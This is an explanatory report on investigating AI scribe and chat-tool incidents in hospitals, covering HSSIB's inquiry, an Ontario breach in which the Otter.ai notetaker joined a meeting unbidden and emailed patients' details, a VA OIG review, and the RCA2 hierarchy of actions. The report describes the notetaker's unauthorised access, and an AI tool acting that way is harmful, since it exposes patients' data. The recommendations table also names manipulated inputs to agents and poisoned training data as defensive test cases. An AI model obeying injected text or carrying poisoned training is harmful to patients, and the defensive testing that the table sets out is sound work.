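In August 2026, HSSIB opened an investigation into AI scribes, also called ambient voice technology. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons for the investigation: hospitals are adopting the tools quickly while their effects on safety are still poorly understood, national work has focused on efficiency, and the processes for recognising and reporting AI incidents may not be developed enough to reveal new risks.

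The investigation covers hospital care for acutely ill adults. It will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what risks they carry, and how people understand responsibility for the scribes' safety, both locally and nationally. HSSIB will use an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general and expects to report in summer 2027. Its announcement does not describe the framework, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it handles problems such as silent updates and outputs that vary from run to run.

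HSSIB has recent experience with hospital software. According to Titcombe, it found in 2026 that electronic prescribing systems varied widely and that hospitals often had to assess complex digital risks themselves, though their expertise was uneven. HSSIB can also hear from doctors who sign notes without reading them and would hesitate to tell an employer.

The inquiry leaves out general practice, where many doctors already use scribes. HSSIB does not name individuals or organisations in its reports, as its interim chief executive told MPs in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. If it applies the same rule to suppliers, a hospital may learn how scribes fail without learning whether its own product fails that way. The products will probably have changed several times by the summer of 2027, so the findings about working practices are likely to stay accurate longer than any error rates.

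### The dispute over HSSIB's independence

When HSSIB began the inquiry, the government was planning to abolish the body and move its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and rates care providers in England. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

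Relying on a 2025 review by Penny Dash, the government argued that England had too many overlapping safety bodies and that their investigations produced many recommendations but little improvement. The Department of Health and Social Care's original fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), argued that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) records Karin Smyth, a health minister, telling MPs that isolation had undermined HSSIB's effectiveness. Investigators would have formed a separate unit within the CQC, and the law would still have prohibited them from passing protected evidence to its inspectors. The transfer would have waited until the CQC had recovered from its own well-known problems.

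Opponents argued that staff would not trust this separation. A nurse who routinely ignores alerts might hesitate to admit it to an organisation that can prosecute the hospital. The CQC itself said it had yet to determine whether any practical arrangement could completely resolve the conflict, Healthcare Management reported in *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. According to Patient Safety Learning, the CQC described a case in which its regulatory arm would ask a court to admit an investigation report as evidence while its investigators opposed the request.

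Another objection was that investigators would find it hard to criticise their own employer. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs that it would be very difficult for a directorate of the CQC to comment on how the CQC managed safety. The opposition spokesperson Caroline Johnson added that ministers would direct most investigation topics, by the government's own assessment.

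The merger's opponents had the better argument about trust, although nobody had measured how many staff would have stayed silent. Their objection about self-criticism applies to the scribe inquiry, because an investigation of national responsibility may have to examine whether CQC inspectors look at hospitals' use of AI. But independence does not make anyone follow HSSIB's advice, and dropping the merger does not address the government's complaint that recommendations are ignored. On 22 October, while the bill was still before Parliament, the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to reflect that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status.

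## What reviews recommend and whether it prevents a repeat

A review protects later patients only if it leads to changes. Two published reviews show what investigators have recommended so far. In Ontario, a privacy regulator responded to a data breach at one hospital. In the United States, inspectors examined how the veterans' health system managed two AI chat tools, but did not investigate any injury.

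### The Ontario notetaker

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met by video for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease. An AI notetaker called Otter.ai joined without notice and recorded the meeting. It then emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to a list of 65 people. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven inpatients the doctors had discussed.

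The notetaker belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, a letter to the hospital dated 27 October 2025, identifies two security gaps that let it join the meeting. The doctor had used a personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had not taken him off the invitation when he left. The meeting therefore stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, it found the link there and joined the meeting, which he did not attend. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, describes the tool as acting as his agent and notes that closing his hospital email account had not removed his personal address from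 the invitation list.

The hospital cancelled the invitation and told all 65 people on the list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former doctor confirmed that he had removed all hospital material from his accounts and devices. The hospital also told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond to that request. On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the seven patients. The other two had died, so the hospital sent one letter to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's record because it knew of no trustee.

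To prevent another breach, the hospital blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its own network. It revised its policy to allow only approved AI tools for any work involving patient information, and told staff to check the participant list before discussing patients. It also added AI to its privacy training, which the doctor had completed in 2021 and 2022, when it did not cover AI.

The commissioner's office made eight further recommendations:

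1. Ask Otter.ai directly to delete any patient information from the meeting.
2. Delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had left, and follow up with any who had received it at an outside address.
3. Change the breach procedure so that the privacy office immediately contacts outside companies itself.
4. Make it clearer in the hospital's policy that staff must use approved devices for work, including meetings.
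5. Audit the process for departing staff, to check that they lose all access at once, including calendar invitations.
6. Enforce a "lobby" for every online meeting about patients, so that the host has to approve each participant.
7. Make sure that the hospital's rules for buying and using AI scribes follow the commissioner's guidance.
8. Add to policies and training that a privacy breach can lead to administrative fines.

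The guidance in the seventh recommendation comes from a presentation on AI in Ontario's health sector. This appears to be *AI in Ontario's Health Sector* (Minutti, 2025), which Minutti gave while a policy adviser at the commissioner's office. The guidance calls for a governance committee, testing before and during use, human oversight and contractual safeguards, among other things. The hospital had until 27 January 2026 to report its progress.

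The commissioner's office relied on the hospital's own account and left several questions open. One is whether any of the 12 people who had left the hospital did so before the meeting. If so, the hospital had failed to remove them from the invitation too, and the failure was not limited to one doctor. The office treated them only as people who might still have the email.

It also did not examine why nobody in the meeting noticed the notetaker, or whether the doctor had told it to join or it had joined by default. The answers could change what needs fixing, because a misleading default setting would be for Otter.ai to fix. The office did not comment on the 85 days that passed before patients heard about the breach. More than a year after the meeting, Otter.ai may still have had the recording, and the letter does not address whether the company had used it for training.

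### The veterans' chat tools

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system, which its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) inspects independently. VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT (which VA built) and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave an early warning that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

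VA OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, with a break during a government shutdown, the inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders of the health system and the IT office. They used Copilot Chat to help review the evidence and checked its output against the originals. They did not test how often the two tools made mistakes in patients' notes.

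VA could not measure how much its staff used chat tools for clinical work. The best clue came from an app where staff shared prompts, the instructions they give a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact", a label that requires safeguards such as testing before use and continuing monitoring. It had not given the chat tools the same label, although staff were using them for similar work.

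VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and considered users responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that staff can copy into a patient's record. One leader said official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Federal policy called for less bureaucracy around AI but also required safeguards in proportion to the risk.

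The inspectors then searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records staff had written with help from a chat tool. The head of AI at VA's patient safety centre told the inspectors that staff might file an event involving AI under the patient's outcome and never mention the tool.

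The inspectors had therefore found a missing safety process, but they did not identify any patient harmed by either tool, or any near miss. To show that errors were likely, they cited a study that found a fabrication rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes. In that study, 44% of the fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

VA OIG made three recommendations to the head of the health system: define which clinical uses of the chat tools are acceptable and who oversees them, evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools, and include AI risks in existing patient safety programmes, with training for staff. The agency agreed with the first "in principle" and fully with the other two. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the first warning. In June 2026, VA OIG listed all three as open.

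After the January warning, VA gave its patient safety centre a place on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting form. But the inspectors did not recommend suspending the tools, so staff could keep using them for clinical work while VA wrote its rules.

### Ranking recommendations by strength

VA's own patient safety centre created the best-known method for judging recommendations like these, the action hierarchy. In 2001 it adapted a ranking of protections against workplace hazards for use in hospitals. The hierarchy is now part of RCA2, the revised form of root cause analysis. *RCA2*, the guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), sorts actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing.

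| Level | Kinds of action | Example for an AI scribe that left out a penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Forcing functions, simpler or standardised processes, equipment tested with users, changes to buildings, direct involvement by leaders | The doctor cannot sign the note until he or she has resolved any difference between the allergies in the draft and those in the recording |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software improvements, more staff, fewer distractions, practice in simulations | The software highlights every allergy that the patient mentioned |
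| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, training | An email reminds doctors to read drafts carefully |

A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible or blocks the next step until someone has taken the right action. IHI's example is a tube for intravenous fluids that does not fit any other device, so preventing a wrong connection does not depend on a tired nurse remembering their training.

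IHI asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review. Weaker actions are often necessary and can protect patients while a better fix is under way, but IHI considers them unlikely to keep working on their own. IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) gives an example in which a hospital finds something abnormal on a patient's chest X-ray, her own doctor never hears about it, and a year later she has advanced lung cancer. Updating the policy on test results would be a weaker action, while having the software automatically send the result to her doctor and require an acknowledgement would be a stronger one.

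IHI rates having two nurses calculate a dose independently as an intermediate action, but having one nurse review another's calculation as a weaker one. The main safeguard for AI scribes, a doctor's review of the draft, is the weaker kind of check because the doctor sees the software's answer first. A hospital that responds to a scribe error by telling doctors to check more carefully is therefore relying on another weaker action after the first one failed.

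Only one of the Ontario recommendations, the compulsory lobby, clearly reaches the top level of this ranking. It is a forcing function because nobody can enter the meeting until the host approves them, though the host may admit a long list of names without reading it. The audit of departures would find problems without fixing them, but it could lead to software that automatically cancels a leaver's invitations. The changes to the breach procedure, the device policy and the warning about fines are weaker actions. Most of the governance framework is too, apart from its testing and contract terms. The two requests for deletion limit the damage from this breach but would not prevent another.

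The hospital's firewall also counts as a stronger action, but it would not have stopped the notetaker because it only blocks people on the hospital's premises, and the doctor had left. Admitting only people signed in with a current hospital account would be more effective. The notetaker could not have entered then, even with the link, although the hospital would need to arrange guest accounts for outside specialists.

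The recommendations to the veterans' agency are harder to grade because they mostly ask it to decide what to do. Rules about acceptable use are a weaker action unless software enforces them, and the agency promised to consider technical controls. Evaluating whether to adopt the scribe's safeguards protects nobody until it leads to a change, such as testing before use. Adding a category to the reporting form is an intermediate action because it improves software, and staff training is a weaker one.

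The hospitals whose staff uploaded patient files to public AI tools also relied mainly on weaker actions, such as retraining staff and reviewing policies. Blocking uploads to unapproved tools would be stronger, provided staff also had an approved tool good enough for the job.

IHI also expects every action to have a completion date, a measure of success and one responsible person with the authority to carry it out. It treats follow-up by a committee as a warning sign of a failing review, because shared responsibility makes it less likely that anyone will act. VA assigned its first two recommendations to a working group with two co-chairs, reporting to a committee. It set a date and planned to report progress, but did not name a result that would show success. Inspectors and privacy regulators do not have to follow RCA2, but if they do not assign an owner to each action, the hospital needs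 to.

### Evidence for the ranking, and its critics

Investigations seldom recommend the actions that the hierarchy ranks highest. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded the recommendations from 300 investigations of serious incidents in Australia. Only 6% were strong, 51% were medium and 43% were weak. Four-fifths of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of studies from several countries, found that less than 7% of recommendations were strong.

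Hospitals are also less likely to finish strong actions. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) followed 148 actions that one American academic hospital chose after 67 safety events. The hospital completed 97.6% of the weak actions, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones. It completed about 11 of only 15 strong actions, compared with 82 weak ones. A hospital's overall completion rate can therefore be high even when many of the most useful actions are unfinished.

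These studies assume that strong actions work better. The most direct test of that assumption is *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events* (2008), in which Mills, Neily and colleagues studied reviews of medication errors at veterans' hospitals. They collected 993 actions and asked patient safety managers at 119 hospitals whether the hospital had carried out each one and how well it had worked. They then examined the 560 actions that the hospitals had fully carried out and measured.

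Managers tended to report improvement more often when the actions included better equipment or computers, changes to care at the bedside, or alerts and forcing functions for ordering drugs. They reported that things were "much better" less often when the actions included training. The hierarchy predicts this pattern, but the correlations were weak, all about 0.1 in size, so the type of action accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the managers' ratings.

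The ratings were also opinions, and a manager who had just paid for new infusion pumps might think they helped. Mills and colleagues conclude that training without other action was associated with worse outcomes, but their data show only that managers were less likely to report a large improvement after it, not that it hurt patients.

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, question whether healthcare should use such a ranking. They applied the older workplace version to 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned, and 35 fell into the weakest usable category. They argue that measures with the same label can differ greatly in quality. "Training" can mean a slideshow or a realistic rehearsal by a whole team, and some successful safety programmes have relied on training. They add that a measure must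 suit the hazard and have the support of staff and managers. The study challenges the reasoning behind the ranking, but it did not measure which of the 42 measures worked, so it does not show that weak measures succeed.

Versions of the ranking also differ. RCA2 counts a standardised process as a stronger action and places forcing functions at the top. Liberati and colleagues, using the workplace version, put standardised procedures in the weakest group and forcing functions in the middle. Because an action's level can depend on which version a hospital chooses, the level alone is not a good reason to adopt the action.

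The Ontario firewall supports the argument about suitability, since it ranks high in the hierarchy but does not address the cause. But the critics' argument does not justify another reminder email. Reviewers can use the hierarchy as a prompt to look for stronger options, then ask whether each one would have interrupted the event they investigated.

### Recommendations for each kind of failure

The next table gives example recommendations for a hospital to adapt. One named person in the role shown should own each recommendation. The suggested deadlines run from the end of the review, except where the work should be done before the tool returns to use.

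| Failure | Recommendation | Owner | Deadline | Measure of success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data exposed by staff | Block uploads to unapproved AI tools and supply an approved one that does the same work | Chief information officer | 30 days for the block, 90 for the tool | Fewer attempted uploads, more use of the approved tool | Try to upload a file of invented patients from a ward computer |
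| Patient data exposed by a vendor | Send only the fields the tool needs, and require deletion on a fixed schedule | Privacy officer | 60 days | Number of records the vendor holds past their deletion date | Include an invented patient and ask the vendor to search for it after that date |
| Manipulated inputs | Prevent an agent from changing orders or sending messages without approval after it reads outside text | Head of clinical software | Before the tool returns | No unapproved order or message leaves the system | Have security testers attack a copy that contains only invented patients |
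| Poisoned training data | Remove the suspect contributor's data and retrain the model | Vendor's head of engineering | Before the model returns | Accuracy in each patient group, including the one affected | Compare the new model with another maker's on the same scans |
| Wrong output | Block signing until the doctor resolves any difference in allergies or doses between draft and recording | Chief medical information officer | 90 days | Missing allergies and wrong doses per 1,000 signed notes | Run several hundred acted consultations with known allergies and doses |
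| Drift or a faulty update | Accept an update only after testing it on the hospital's own stored cases | Head of clinical AI | 60 days | Share of updates tested before use | Run both versions on the same cases and count alerts lost as well as gained |
| Use outside the intended purpose | State the tool's main limitation beside every result | Vendor's product manager | 90 days | Share of users who can explain what a normal result does not rule out | Give patients sample results and ask what they would do next |
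| Outage | Keep a fallback that staff can use without the AI tool | Head of nursing | 30 days | Time until staff have the information they need | Switch the tool off for an hour, on a planned day |

A process measure shows whether the hospital did what it had promised, such as testing every update, while an outcome measure shows whether something improved for patients. IHI recommends using both. In its example, a hospital introduces technology to make staff clean their hands. The hospital could watch 100 encounters with patients, expecting 95% compliance, and later check whether infections had fallen by 20%. The compliance result arrives within days, but the hospital needs the infection result to know whether the technology was worth buying.

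Some measures can mislead. After a hospital blocks uploads, upload attempts on its own computers may fall because staff have switched to their phones, so the first row also includes use of the approved tool. If blocked attempts fall and approved use doesn't rise, the hospital should ask staff how they now do the work.

*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from the American Society for Health Care Risk Management (ASHRM), recommends meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting to check progress. It also recommends auditing whether the changes have lasted for 12 to 18 months. AI systems may need more frequent checks, because a vendor could update an AI scribe several times in 18 months and undo the repair.

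### Suspending a tool and bringing it back

A hospital often has to decide whether to suspend a tool before it knows what went wrong. IHI expects a review to take 30 to 45 days, but it wants the hospital to make the situation safe immediately and rate the risk within 72 hours. Suspension is justified if the same failure could kill or seriously injure someone and staff cannot reliably catch it, as when an AI scribe leaves out penicillin allergies. It is also justified if patient data is still leaking or an attacker may still have access.

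Suspending a tool can also harm patients who benefit from it. Switching off the invented deterioration score after its faulty update would have removed the alerts that still worked, so returning to the old version would have been safer. Often the hospital needs to suspend only one function of a tool. Doctors could type allergies and doses themselves while the scribe drafts the rest of the note, or a clinic could let an agent read messages but stop it from requesting refills.

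Before the tool returns, the hospital should be able to show that:

- it knows which version failed, and which version it is about to switch on;
- the new version handles the case that failed, and many different ones, with enough repeated runs to detect a fault that appears only occasionally;
- clinicians who will use the tool have tried it on realistic cases, including some with deliberate errors;
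- the fallback works if the hospital has to suspend the tool again;
- one person is monitoring a stated measure and knows what result would trigger another suspension;
- a senior leader has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

IHI holds that only an organisation's top leaders can accept risk on its behalf. The final decision should not belong to the vendor or to the manager whose project depends on the tool.

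VA's safeguards for high-impact AI are largely similar. They include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, remedies for people affected, and feedback from users and the public. VA applies them to tools it is introducing, but a tool that has just failed deserves at least as much scrutiny.

Sometimes the reviewers never find the cause, perhaps because the vendor has replaced the failed version. The tool could still return to use if a separate safeguard would stop the harm. For example, the prescribing software could require the doctor to ask the patient about allergies before ordering an antibiotic, whatever the AI scribe had written. Without such a safeguard, passing tests is a weak reason to trust a new version, because nobody knows which fault to test for.

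The vendor should repair the fault for all its customers, because a special setting at the hospital that complained would leave the others exposed. It should tell them which versions had the fault and on which dates, so that each can search for affected patients. It should also add the failed case to the tests it runs before every release, because a later update can bring an old fault back. If the vendor uses another company's language model, it may need to stop that company's updates from reaching hospitals automatically. The hospital can write these duties into the contract along with its terms on logs and versions. If the vendor refuses, the hospital may have to rely on its own controls, or leave the vendor and make sure it deletes the hospital's data.

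Other hospitals need a warning early enough to act on it. VA OIG published its preliminary finding almost five months before the full report, and VA began to respond in the meantime. In Ontario, the hospital planned to share its new training with other hospitals, and the commissioner issued guidance on AI scribes for the whole health sector in early 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. That guidance came more than a year after the notetaker joined the meeting, and during that time any hospital with an outdated invitation list was open to the same breach. A useful first warning can be short, as long as it gives the product and version, the danger, what to do today and what the investigators do not yet know.

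### Whether any of this reduces harm

Hospitals have routinely reviewed incidents and recommended changes for decades, but Bowditch and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incident investigations in healthcare make patients safer. Some of the more favourable results come from veterans' hospitals. Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022), in *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?*, found ten studies of changes that those hospitals had made after root cause analyses, and all ten reported improvement. However, the studies all looked back at past events and measured success in different ways. Hospitals may also be more likely to write up the changes that worked.

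PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, a US government primer, describes a 2013 study in which veterans' hospitals that did more root cause analyses had lower rates of adverse events. The analyses may have helped, or well-run, well-staffed hospitals may both investigate more and injure fewer people. None of this research concerned AI incidents.

A single hospital can rarely tell from injuries whether a repair has worked. Suppose a group of clinics has on average one serious allergic reaction a year because its AI scribe leaves out allergies. The clinics repair the scribe and have no such reaction the next year. Even if the repair did nothing, there was a 37% chance of that happening. The chance of going three years without a reaction would be only 5%, but the vendor would have changed the software many times by then.

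Counting omissions gives an answer much sooner. If the old version left out the allergy in 10 of 500 test conversations and the repaired version leaves it out in 1, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The clinics would then know that the scribe had improved, but not how many injuries the repair had prevented, because doctors, pharmacists and patients may already have been catching most of the omissions.

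To measure how a fix affects patients, many hospitals would have to introduce it at different times, in random order, and record injuries in the same way. That would be expensive, and hospitals could not ethically delay an obvious fix. A delay would be more acceptable for measures of uncertain value, such as extra training or a second reader for AI drafts, which are also the measures hospitals adopt most often.
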